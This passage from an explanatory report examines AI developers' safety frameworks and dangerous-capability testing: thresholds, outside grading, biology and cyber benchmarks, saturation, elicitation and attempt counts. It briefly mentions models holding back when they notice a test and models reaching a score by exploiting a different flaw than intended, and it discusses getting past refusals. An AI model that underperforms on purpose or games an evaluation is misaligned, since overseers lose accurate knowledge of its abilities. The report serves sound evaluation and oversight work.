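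The underlying model did about three times as well as human experts on questions about handling viruses, which the reassuring answer rate did not show. This matters because safeguards can fail. A user who finds a phrasing that the filter misses, or a thief who copies the model and removes its refusals, gets the model that scored 60 or 71 percent. xAI recognised this to some extent and added filters for biological and chemical weapons because of Grok 4's abilities in those fields, but the framework set no score at which xAI had to add them.

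A figure like 1 in 20 is useful in a rule that ties safeguards to risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, distinguish a key risk indicator, which tracks how dangerous a model could be, from a key control indicator, which tracks how well the safeguards work. If the model scores above a certain level on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a certain level on the control indicator. For example, a rule could require a model that beats human virologists to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. xAI published the limit on restricted queries but not the capability level that would trigger it.

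The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 no longer sets a maximum answer rate or a maximum for dishonesty, and it does not name MASK or any other benchmark. Instead, xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and incorporates appropriate safety margins. The sentence is identical to one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published a month earlier. xAI does not state its tiers, whereas OpenAI sets out tiers for three of its four risk categories.

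Dropping the only two numerical conditions looks like a material change, which under SB 53 needs a published justification. The new text does not mention the old limits.

### The case for numbers and the case for descriptions

Stelling and colleagues argue that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, assess whether its plans are adequate, and determine whether it has kept its word. A published number would help with each of these. If a developer has committed to adding safeguards at a score of 60 and its last three models scored 30, 41 and 52, its customers can anticipate the safeguards. If a rival waits until 80 on the same test, everyone can see which company is more cautious. And a state attorney general who has to prove that a company departed from its framework would find it easier to show that a result of 6 percent exceeds a threshold of 1 in 20 than to show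 that some assistance was "meaningful".

Even a poor numerical limit can help outsiders hold a developer to account. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls xAI's limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety, but it also uses one of them to criticize xAI. xAI had dismissed concerns about the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The post points out that the limit in the framework applied to every deployment, with no exception for coding models. That objection would have taken longer to make if xAI had only promised to keep dishonesty "acceptably low".

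As the Grok episode shows, a numerical threshold predicts a company's decisions only if the company acts on it. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to its deployment decisions, which made the thresholds effectively non-binding. Scores can also be hard to compare, because two companies can use the same benchmark but give their models different tools, different numbers of attempts or, as with xAI's text-only virology questions, different parts of the test. Numbers make commitments easier to check and enforce, which gives companies a reason to avoid them under SB 53. xAI had both limits in place before SB 53 took effect and removed them six months afterwards. Its reasons are not public, so the timing may be a coincidence.

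Microsoft makes the most direct case for descriptions. In the passage METR quotes, the company says qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while understanding of how to assess frontier risk is still new and changing. The strongest practical reason to use descriptions is saturation, when models reach the top score on a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and experts then tried the model on real systems. A framework that defined the Critical level as an ExploitBench score would have left OpenAI with a perfect result it did not trust, but OpenAI could still use a description of what the model could do to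 hardened systems.

But this is an argument for replacing numbers when they stop being informative. SB 53 allows that if the developer publishes the change and its reasons. Even a number that was later replaced would have been useful, because the public would have known in advance that a score near 100 percent called for a response.

A second worry is that indicators mislead. Answering questions about virology is different from growing a virus, and a novice with a model that scores 71 percent might still contaminate every sample. xAI makes a similar point in its model card, noting that a high score shows a greater capability to enable weapons development, not necessarily a greater risk. This is true, but companies use indicators whether or not they publish them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to "pre-determined" levels of performance as signs that a model may have reached a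 threshold, but it does not give the levels. If one of them is badly chosen, keeping it private prevents outsiders from pointing out the mistake.

Finally, companies can game numerical thresholds. Developers are tempted to train for high scores on most benchmarks, but a company under commercial pressure would want a low score on these tests. It could give the model few attempts, or train it to do badly on the tested topics while leaving related knowledge intact. Outside testers could catch some of the first problem, and keeping the questions secret while publishing only the pass mark would reduce the second. Descriptive thresholds are much easier to game, because a company can stay below a threshold of "meaningful" assistance by deciding that the assistance was not meaningful.

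The objections to numbers seem right about how a threshold should be defined. The definition should stay in words, because no benchmark score is the same thing as the ability to help build a weapon. But the objections seem weak as reasons for a company not to publish its working figures.

### Publishing indicative numbers in advance

A developer could therefore take a middle course by keeping a description as the threshold and publishing, before testing, a figure that it will normally treat as a sign that a model has reached it. The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* has a sample clause of this kind. It describes a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, for about the same cost as hiring human experts or less. The accompanying figure is that, with good elicitation, the model solves "with 50% reliability" cyber challenges that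 would take a median human expert eight hours.

To apply this, testers would time a group of experts on a range of challenges, pick the challenges that took a median of about eight hours, and check whether the model solves half of them. Because the clause does not depend on a particular benchmark, testers can write new challenges and time people on those when the old ones leak or become too familiar, without changing the threshold.

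OpenAI already has something similar in one place. A model reaches the Critical level for AI self-improvement if it brings about a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and keeps this up for several months. The number is about events in the world, so it cannot saturate the way a test can. Its weakness is that it can be measured only after several months of such progress have happened, which is why OpenAI itself labels it a lagging indicator, and only OpenAI has the data to measure it.

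Suppose the developer of the imaginary Orchard 3 had put this sentence in its framework: "We will normally treat a model as having reached our biological threshold if it answers 61 of our 100 laboratory questions correctly, which is the score of working virologists." Orchard 3 got 52, so the rule does not apply. The next model gets 70. The developer may still decide that this model is below the threshold, perhaps because the questions had leaked, but it has to say so publicly and give its reason. It has to do the same again if the model after that scores 75. Readers may find one such explanation convincing, but they would start to doubt the explanations by the third.

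This would let people see that a figure was lenient before there was a finished product waiting for approval, though it would not stop a company from picking one.

The EU's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers defined in terms of model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Developers therefore have to think ahead, because a framework can no longer give any warning once their best model has reached every tier. It is less clear whether "measurable" requires an actual number. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds" and its CBRN tiers as a system that "quantifies" capabilities, but neither includes a score. However, the published document is only a summary of OpenAI's framework for the EU, and the full text may contain figures that the AI Office could check but the public could not.

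Even there, OpenAI would not rely on a number alone. It writes that its final determination reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but OpenAI does not treat a high score as proof that it has. This approach is scientifically sensible, but a reader who had every test score would still not know how OpenAI weighed the evidence.

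### How outside graders scored the frameworks

Two groups have graded the frameworks systematically. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, giving quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. The criteria come from a proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises responsibility for them.

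Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The graders calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, which is three times the median but still well short of a full score.

The part most relevant to thresholds is risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a company is prepared to accept. Ideally a company would express it as a probability and a severity, such as no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills 1,000 people. Every company scored below 25 percent on this. The graders found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions, quantitative or qualitative. A description can be measurable without a benchmark score. For example, two observers would usually agree on whether "a biology graduate with no laboratory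 experience completes this procedure within a month" had happened.

They also noticed that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, as Meta arguably does with the word "uniquely", and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

The graders behind these percentages scored whether a document contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. They acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal that supplied the criteria. A grader who thought nuclear power was the wrong model for software would have produced different totals. The low scores on risk tolerance are harder to dismiss, because readers can check that the frameworks state no probability.

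In July 2026, a Future of Life Institute panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concerned frameworks. On frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks but still got a D-, largely because of the Chinese regulations they operate under. DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

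The institute writes in its summary that the updated frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". Its recommendations to the four highest-ranked companies are more pointed. It asks OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before xAI's new framework took effect. xAI got a D, the lowest grade among the five Western companies with a graded framework, although at that time it was the only one of them that had published numerical limits for releasing a model.

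## Identifying which tests were run and how they were scored

A developer's system card lists the tests that might show a model has reached one of the developer's thresholds, but they are usually scattered through the card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the order of Anthropic's November 2026 card, which puts biological tests in section 2.2, an outside evaluation of AI research ability in 2.3.6, cyber tests in chapter 3 and influence campaigns in 5.1.3.

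It helps to make an inventory, with a line for each test and six entries on the line:

- the name of the test and who wrote it
- the version, and whether the developer ran all of it
- the number of items
- how an answer earns credit
- the comparison group, such as human experts or an earlier model
- whether the company released the same model that it tested

Developers often run only part of a well-known test under its usual name, so it is easy to overlook which version they used. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 only 34 of the 40 hacking challenges in CVE-Bench. A model that solves 17 of the 34 scores 50 percent, but it would score 42.5 percent on the full set if it failed the other six. Tests also change from one system card to the next. OpenAI's virology test had 350 questions in spring 2026 and 322 in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

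The institute's July 2026 index has this kind of inventory for nine companies, with page references. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are long, and xAI's is short. The institute found no tests of dangerous capabilities for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral.

### Troubleshooting questions in biology

TroubleshootingBench, a well-described test, appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and was still in use for Astra. OpenAI suspects that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. This skill includes tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down.

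For one test, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics to write out protocols (step-by-step laboratory procedures) that they had used themselves. Anyone who started from a published protocol had to change several steps significantly, which makes it harder for a model to recall the answer. The scientists then wrote three questions for each protocol. Each question contains a realistic mistake, such as a badly mixed sample, and describes the failed result. The model has to find and correct the mistake.

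After independent experts reviewed it, OpenAI's test had 52 protocols and 156 questions. Another twelve PhD-level experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4 percent, as its indicator. With twelve participants, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-best scores, so one or two unusually good participants could move it noticeably.

This fills in most of an inventory line, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it scores the short answers or give a sample question.

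Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gave much less detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three system cards from spring 2025 against a reporting checklist. It found that Anthropic had used a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" about biological weapons and specific steps in the "weaponization pathway". A reader can't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a vague summary would earn the same credit as detailed instructions.

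Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary. The drawback seems small, since one question out of 33 would do little to help later models memorise the test.

The number of questions also affects how reliable a score is. If a model answers about half the questions correctly, the margin of error from the choice of questions alone is roughly 17 percentage points either way on a 33-question test and about 8 points on a 156-question test.

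TroubleshootingBench is one of four tests that OpenAI used to judge whether Astra could help novices make known biological weapons:

| Test | Items | How an answer earns credit | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, from SecureBio | 322 questions, some with images, each with 4 to 10 statements | The model must select every true statement and no false ones | 31%, the estimated 80th percentile of 36 virologists |
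| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions about errors in published protocols | Short answer; marking method not stated | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, built with Gryphon Scientific | 60 questions with four choices each | One correct choice | 80%, the experts' consensus |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on 52 unpublished protocols | Short answer; marking method not stated | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts |

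Unlike the other three tests, the tacit knowledge test compares models with a consensus score. This score takes the experts' most common answer to each question and marks those answers as if one person had given them. It is usually higher than most individuals' scores because people make different mistakes, which the majority outvotes. OpenAI's GPT-5 card also reports the 80th percentile of individual experts on this test as 63 percent. Astra scored 63.33 percent, about level with that percentile and well below the consensus.

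### The Virology Capabilities Test in two forms

Results on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) show that question format can hide a difference between models. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it used a single-answer version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the earlier model o1, so anyone reading o3's system card would have concluded that it was no better at virology.

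SecureBio later tested o3 and o1 in the format it recommends, which requires the model to identify every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation for the o3 card because SecureBio published it after the card came out.

In the single-answer form, a model with partial knowledge can succeed by picking the one statement it identifies as clearly true, without judging the others. In the multiple-answer form, a mistake about any statement makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each question has five statements and that a model's mistakes are independent. A model that judges 81 percent of statements correctly would get 35 percent of questions right (0.81^5), while one that judges 85 percent correctly would get 44 percent right. A small difference in knowledge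 can therefore produce a gap like the one SecureBio found. Random guesses also succeed less often, one time in 32 when the model must mark each of five statements true or false, compared with one time in five when it must pick the only correct one.

The difference in form may not explain the whole gap, since OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. Reed and colleagues suggest only that scores on the easier form could have reached their ceiling.

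Refusals also complicate the scoring. Astra answered 55.78 percent of the virology questions correctly. OpenAI also reported a cautious upper estimate of 63.11 percent, which counts refusals as correct answers. The difference implies that Astra refused about 7 percent of the questions. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the count, which would give Astra a score of about 60 percent. All three figures are legitimate, but comparing one developer's upper estimate with another's raw score would be a mistake.

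xAI and SecureBio reported different scores for Grok 4. xAI's card gives 60 percent for the API version on the text-only questions, while SecureBio measured 45.8 percent, according to a table in OpenAI's GPT-5 card. xAI and SecureBio may have used different question forms, tools or versions of the model. Grok 4 scored about twice as high as human experts by SecureBio's figure and almost three times as high by xAI's. Both comparisons are rough because the human score of about 22 percent covers the whole test, including questions with images.

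Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but gave no human scores. A reader could see that Gemini was improving but not whether it had reached a level that should cause concern. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

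The VCT comparison somewhat overstates Gemini's performance relative to humans, because the humans took the harder multiple-answer form and Gemini took the easier one. That mismatch does not affect the other tests, and Google DeepMind could have added the human scores with very little work. Its card was better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's in one respect, since it alone gave confidence intervals for the virology results.

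### Break-ins on practice targets

Most cyber tests give the model a computer and a target to attack. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the target contains a hidden piece of text called a flag, which the model must retrieve to show that it has broken in. For GPT-5, OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges, which an in-house expert sorted into high-school, college and professional levels. The college and professional challenges had to involve a chain of at least two steps and could not be solvable just by copying a textbook example. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

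These challenges test separate skills. An emulated network tests whether a model can combine them, because the model has to find its own way from a first foothold to a goal. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on five scenarios and described each one. In the hardest, an imitation online shop, the model had to insert database commands through the website, reuse valid login details and carry out the steps in a workable order. OpenAI ran every scenario with and without a rough plan of attack.

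The main GPT-5 reasoning model solved none of the five scenarios by itself. With the plan, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones. The second result is useful because a score of zero can't show whether a model nearly succeeded or never got started. Five scenarios is a small set, though, and OpenAI had expanded it to 15 by the time of GPT-5.5.

The Future of Life Institute found two cyber tests in xAI's model card for Grok 4.1: the multiple-choice cyber questions in WMDP and the capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench. xAI compared the results with other models' scores but did not assign Grok 4.1 a risk level.

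A company can also publish a cyber score without treating it as a safety result. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model tries to reproduce known software flaws. Anthropic used it in its cyber assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 and reported the model's success on a single attempt. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on the same test, but the institute notes that Z.ai presented the score as a benchmark result unrelated to risk assessment. An inventory should include the figure and note that Z.ai drew no conclusion about danger from it.

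By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were using two newer tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which are scored very differently. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model can demonstrate 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program. OpenAI counts the different abilities a model shows across five attempts. A model that shows eight of the 16 gets 50 percent for that flaw, and a model that takes control once gets 100 percent.

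ExploitGym has 869 challenges and gives no partial credit. To pass a challenge, the model must take control of a remote target and retrieve a flag using the flaw that the challenge is about. An AI judge checks that the model did not succeed through a different bug.

This difference affected what Astra's perfect ExploitBench score meant. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the supplied flaw, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to take control. This would have scored zero under ExploitGym's rules. Remembering an old attack is still a dangerous ability, but it is less worrying than being able to develop a new one.

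### AI research tasks

Tests of AI research ability measure whether a model could speed up the development of its successors. RE-Bench is a public set of seven machine learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. Google DeepMind used it for Gemini 3.1 Pro and scaled the results against human solutions. The Future of Life Institute records that Google DeepMind left out two tasks because they need internet access. Google DeepMind's average is therefore not comparable with one that covers all seven.

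OpenAI relies more on its own research work. Its debugging test for Astra has 41 real bugs from internal experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 percent, which matches 32 out of 41. The test resembles the work OpenAI worries about automating, and the questions are unlikely to be on the internet. But nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test on a competitor's model or check whether the bugs were typical.

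OpenAI describes its NanoGPT task in enough detail for a reader to interpret the score. The model gets one graphics processor and some code for training a small language model, and tries to speed up the training without losing quality. The score is the proportion of training time saved. If the original code takes 100 minutes and the model's version takes 40, the score is 60 percent. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent.

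The same card has a much vaguer entry for KernelGen 1P, a test of writing efficient low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI explains what the model has to do but not how many tasks there are, sums up the result in the text as "performs strongly", and gives no human comparison.

An inventory should also record whether a test affected the developer's decision. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks such as speeding up code and training models, but the institute notes that Anthropic did not use these tasks to decide whether the model had crossed its AI research threshold. Anthropic relied instead on the trend in a combined capability score and on staff members' experience of working with the model, so the task scores, though informative about the model's abilities, explain little about the decision.

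The outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 also rested on a narrow set of tests. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can verify. It based this judgment mainly on the model's performance on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

### Trials with people

Biological thresholds usually concern how much a model helps people, and an uplift trial measures this directly. Anthropic ran two before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. One tested whether a model could serve as an "expert creative biologist". In the other, PhD-level experts tried to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. That task is closer to the real threat than a quiz, but a protocol that looks right on paper can still fail in the laboratory.

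Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which novices attempted tasks from a biological threat scenario, including the physical work. Some participants had access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded the trial.

Google DeepMind included preliminary results from this trial in its evidence on Gemini 3 Pro and referred readers of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to the same report. Both models are newer than the one in the trial. A trial of an older model can set a rough minimum for how much a later model would help, if the later model is at least as capable, but it can't show that the later model is safe.

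Several 2026 cards report no new trial. The Future of Life Institute found none for Claude Opus 4.7, and no mention of one in the documents specific to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark. xAI's November 2025 card for Grok 4.1 did not mention one either. The institute also found that OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since the GPT-5 card. In September, OpenAI cited "previous wet-lab uplift studies" as part of its evidence on Astra, but the section on biological tests gives no participant numbers or results from them.

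One likely reason is time. A laboratory trial needs participants, equipment and weeks of work, and a developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

The missing trials matter less if a company already assumes that its model has the dangerous capability. OpenAI gives Astra the safeguards for a model that can help novices, and it says that evidence from further trials could change that classification, so a trial might show that the safeguards are stricter than necessary. A trial would matter more for a higher threshold that a company believes its model has not reached, such as Anthropic's CB-2, which covers help with novel weapons. Trials with novices would not settle whether a model has reached CB-2, because that threshold concerns what the model adds to the work of experts.

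### Whether the tested model is the released one

Developers often test several versions of a model during training. In spring 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta ran their final tests on the versions they released, according to the institute. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of tests but described the changes. Such a description is an acceptable substitute for testing the released version if it lets a reader judge whether the changes could have affected the scores.

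A product name may not be enough to show which products a test result applies to. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A test of Mythos's virology knowledge therefore also measures the knowledge behind Fable's safeguards, but a test of how often Mythos refuses dangerous requests would reveal little about Fable.

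Outside testers usually get an early version of a model. METR based its conclusions about Mythos 5.2 on an earlier snapshot and wrote them up on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. SecureBio also tested Astra before it was finished. If training continued after the snapshot, the public model may be more capable than the tested version, so an inventory needs the date or name of the version tested.

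### Saturated tests and their replacements

A saturated test, on which models score close to the maximum, can hide large differences between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that this happened in spring 2026 with many of the cyber benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks, but the gap was hard to see until the models were compared on newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

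Developers noticed the problem too. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96 percent of Anthropic's Cybench challenges on a single attempt, and Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all of its capture-the-flag tests. The Astra card shows how OpenAI replaced tests that had saturated or had other defects:

| Retired test | Problem | What OpenAI used for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench | Saturated | Four newer public tests, two internal ones and expert-supervised attacks on real software |
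| Protein binding | The name of a variable gave away part of the answer | Three tests built from unpublished laboratory data |
| DNA design | Another AI model's predictions served as the answer key | The same three tests |
| Monorepo-Bench, on changes to OpenAI's own code | Close to saturation | A suite with debugging, training and data science tasks |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A, on past research problems | Some problems had no solution under test conditions | The same suite |

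Scores on a replacement test can approach the maximum almost immediately. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI added for Astra, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Its 262 programs were built from 19 privately written ones so that a model could not have seen them in training. Astra solved 99.2 percent of them within four attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 68.7 percent. The test showed a clear improvement between these two models, but it has almost no room left to measure further gains.

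Developers can also test a model on real software instead of fixed questions. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, with experts supervising but forbidden to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. The operating system took less than 12 hours. This kind of test can't become too easy in the way a quiz can, and it is much closer to the harm described in the threshold. But it produces a few successes or failures instead of a score, and outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test because the company withheld the product names for security reasons.

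OpenAI used unpublished experimental results in new tests for its highest biological threshold. One of these tests uses measurements of 411 small changes to a human protein called SHP2. The model receives the results for about half of the changes and predicts the rest. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Astra scored 0.40, below the provisional indicator of 0.60 that OpenAI set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

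The new test uses unpublished data, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, but it has no human baseline. The survey records what score experts think would be worrying, whereas the human figures for TroubleshootingBench come from experts who took the test. OpenAI says the indicator is difficult to set.

A low score can also be misleading. The retired protein binding test asked Astra to identify which of five candidate proteins attached to a target. Astra scored 0.0 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each question had exactly one correct candidate, so picking one at random would score about 20 percent if a single correct pick earned credit. Astra was not told how many candidates were correct and may have chosen several or none. Its zero therefore probably reflects how it responded to the format more than its knowledge of proteins.

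A benchmark can be saturated at a score well below 100 percent. OpenAI believes that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, although Astra answered only 48.44 percent of the questions correctly, or 63.46 percent with refusals counted as correct. The OpenAI card doesn't explain this judgement, but some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have disputed answers, which would prevent any model from getting a perfect score.

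Developers have been updating their tests at different rates. In an outside review of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR traced the newest automated test it knew of for the CB-2 threshold to the Claude Opus 4.8 card of 28 May 2026. That test, on designing RNA sequences, was a few months old when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Older tests can still be useful, and they make it easier to compare a model with earlier ones. Readers can check whether the scores still leave room for a better model to stand out.

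## Judging how hard the developer tried to bring out the capability

Even a test with room for higher scores can understate a model's ability if the developer did little to help the model succeed. A model that breaks into a practice network can do at least that much, but one that fails may lack the ability, or it may have run out of time, lacked a tool, refused, or noticed the test and held back. A score from a sound test is therefore a lower bound on ability, and readers can learn little from a low score until they know how the developer tried to elicit the capability.

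Elicitation can make a large difference to measured performance. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The paper cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A developer that uses only a bare prompt may therefore report results typical of a model trained with much less compute.

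Some failures have mundane causes. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how staff reviewed 6,390 records of automated tests and found refusals and faulty tool use. An automatic marker would count these the same as any other failure.

### What a full account would contain

To interpret a low score, a reader needs the developer to state:

- the exact version of the model
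- whether the model still had its trained refusals
- the prompts
- the tools and the scaffolding, which is the software that runs a model in a loop, carries out its commands and returns the results
- the number of attempts, and whether the model found out that an attempt had failed
- the limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that measure how much a model reads and writes
- any fine-tuning for the test
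- how many people worked on elicitation, and for how long

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) touches on all of these in Appendices 3.2 and 3.4. Appendix 3.2 gives computing time, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as examples of what to adapt. Under Appendix 3.4, which deals with resources, testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who look for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. The appendix also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

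AISI's protocol deals more with how to run the experiments. Researchers set a baseline, do a pilot study, and record techniques that failed as well as those that worked. A reader could use this record to judge whether more effort would have raised the score. If the last three techniques a team tried each added ten points, another would probably have raised the score further, but if they added nothing, the team may have been close to the model's limit.

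AISI's examples of techniques include choosing the best of several answers and having copies of a model criticise each other. They do not include fine-tuning, although METR (2024) had already recommended at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. METR described its advice at the time as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Like the code, the protocol relates the effort to the likely attacker. AISI varies its elicitation to represent people with different skills and computing budgets. A developer giving a full account would therefore also say which attackers it had in mind. For example, ten prompts written in an afternoon might represent a lone amateur fairly well, but not a criminal group with programmers.

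### Removing the refusals

Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses a test question about growing a virus, it gets no credit even if it could have answered correctly, so its score depends on both its capability and how often it refuses. Testing a helpful-only model, which lacks the trained refusals, largely avoids this problem.

Switching off the filters around a model does not remove the refusals it learned in training. In its GPT-5.5 card, for example, OpenAI reports rates of unsafe output that exclude the effect of the other layers of its safety system, but the model it tested could still refuse requests.

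Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 shows why testing both versions is useful. The ordinary model refused when tested on running an online influence campaign. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run one by itself. A reader who saw only the refusal could not have known whether safety depended on the model continuing to refuse.

Developers without a helpful-only model can count refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI did for one of Astra's virology scores. But this doesn't correct for answers in which the model complies but leaves out the useful part.

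Tests of a helpful-only model may still understate the capability an attacker could get. Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. Removing the model's refusals would not necessarily restore those abilities, but someone who stole the model might be able to restore them with fine-tuning. A low cyber score for Opus 4.7 is therefore good evidence of what customers can do with it, but weaker evidence of what a thief could do.

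### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its chance of succeeding at least once is:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 12 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 26% |
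| 10% | 10% | 72% | 96% |
| 30% | 30% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A model that solves a task one time in ten can score 10 percent with one attempt, 72 percent with 12 and 96 percent with 30. Developers used these attempt counts in their capture-the-flag tests in the first half of 2026. The Future of Life Institute lists pass@12 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a range from pass@1 to pass@30 for Meta's Muse Spark, and pass@1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing the OpenAI and Anthropic scores directly would make OpenAI's model look more dangerous even if the two were equally good. The challenges also differed, since Anthropic used a set of 35 from Cybench and OpenAI used its own collection.

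The formula can't convert one developer's benchmark score into another's, because a benchmark score is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Two models could each score 10 percent with one attempt per task. If the first has a 10 percent chance of solving every task on each attempt, it scores 72 percent with 12 attempts. If the second always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, its score stays at 10 percent. Meta's range is the most useful of the three formats because it shows how quickly the score rises with more attempts, and a reader can find the score for the number of attempts that another developer used.

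The number of runs behind a figure also matters. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times to estimate pass@12, which is usually calculated as the chance that a random 12 of the 16 runs include at least one success. A challenge solved in only one run would score 12/16, or 75 percent, and one solved in two runs would score 95 percent. At pass@1, a challenge solved in one of 16 runs would score about 6 percent.

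Even careful readers can confuse the metric labels. One entry in the institute's July index describes Anthropic's Cybench measure as pass@10, while two others describe it as pass@1, the second noting ten trials per challenge. Anthropic's result was 96 percent, which at pass@1 means the model almost never failed, whereas a model could get the same score at pass@10 by solving each challenge only 28 percent of the time.

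The formula applies to separate runs that start afresh, not to several tries within one run, where the model can learn from a mistake. Meta allowed up to 100 flag submissions per challenge, so its "one attempt" may have given the model more chances than Anthropic's did.

The most relevant count depends on the danger. Someone attacking software can usually tell when an attack has worked, so eleven failures may waste little more than computing time. But if only one of twelve protocols for making a virus is correct, finding it might take months in a laboratory, so the chance that a single answer is right is probably the better guide.

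### How much a larger budget changes the score

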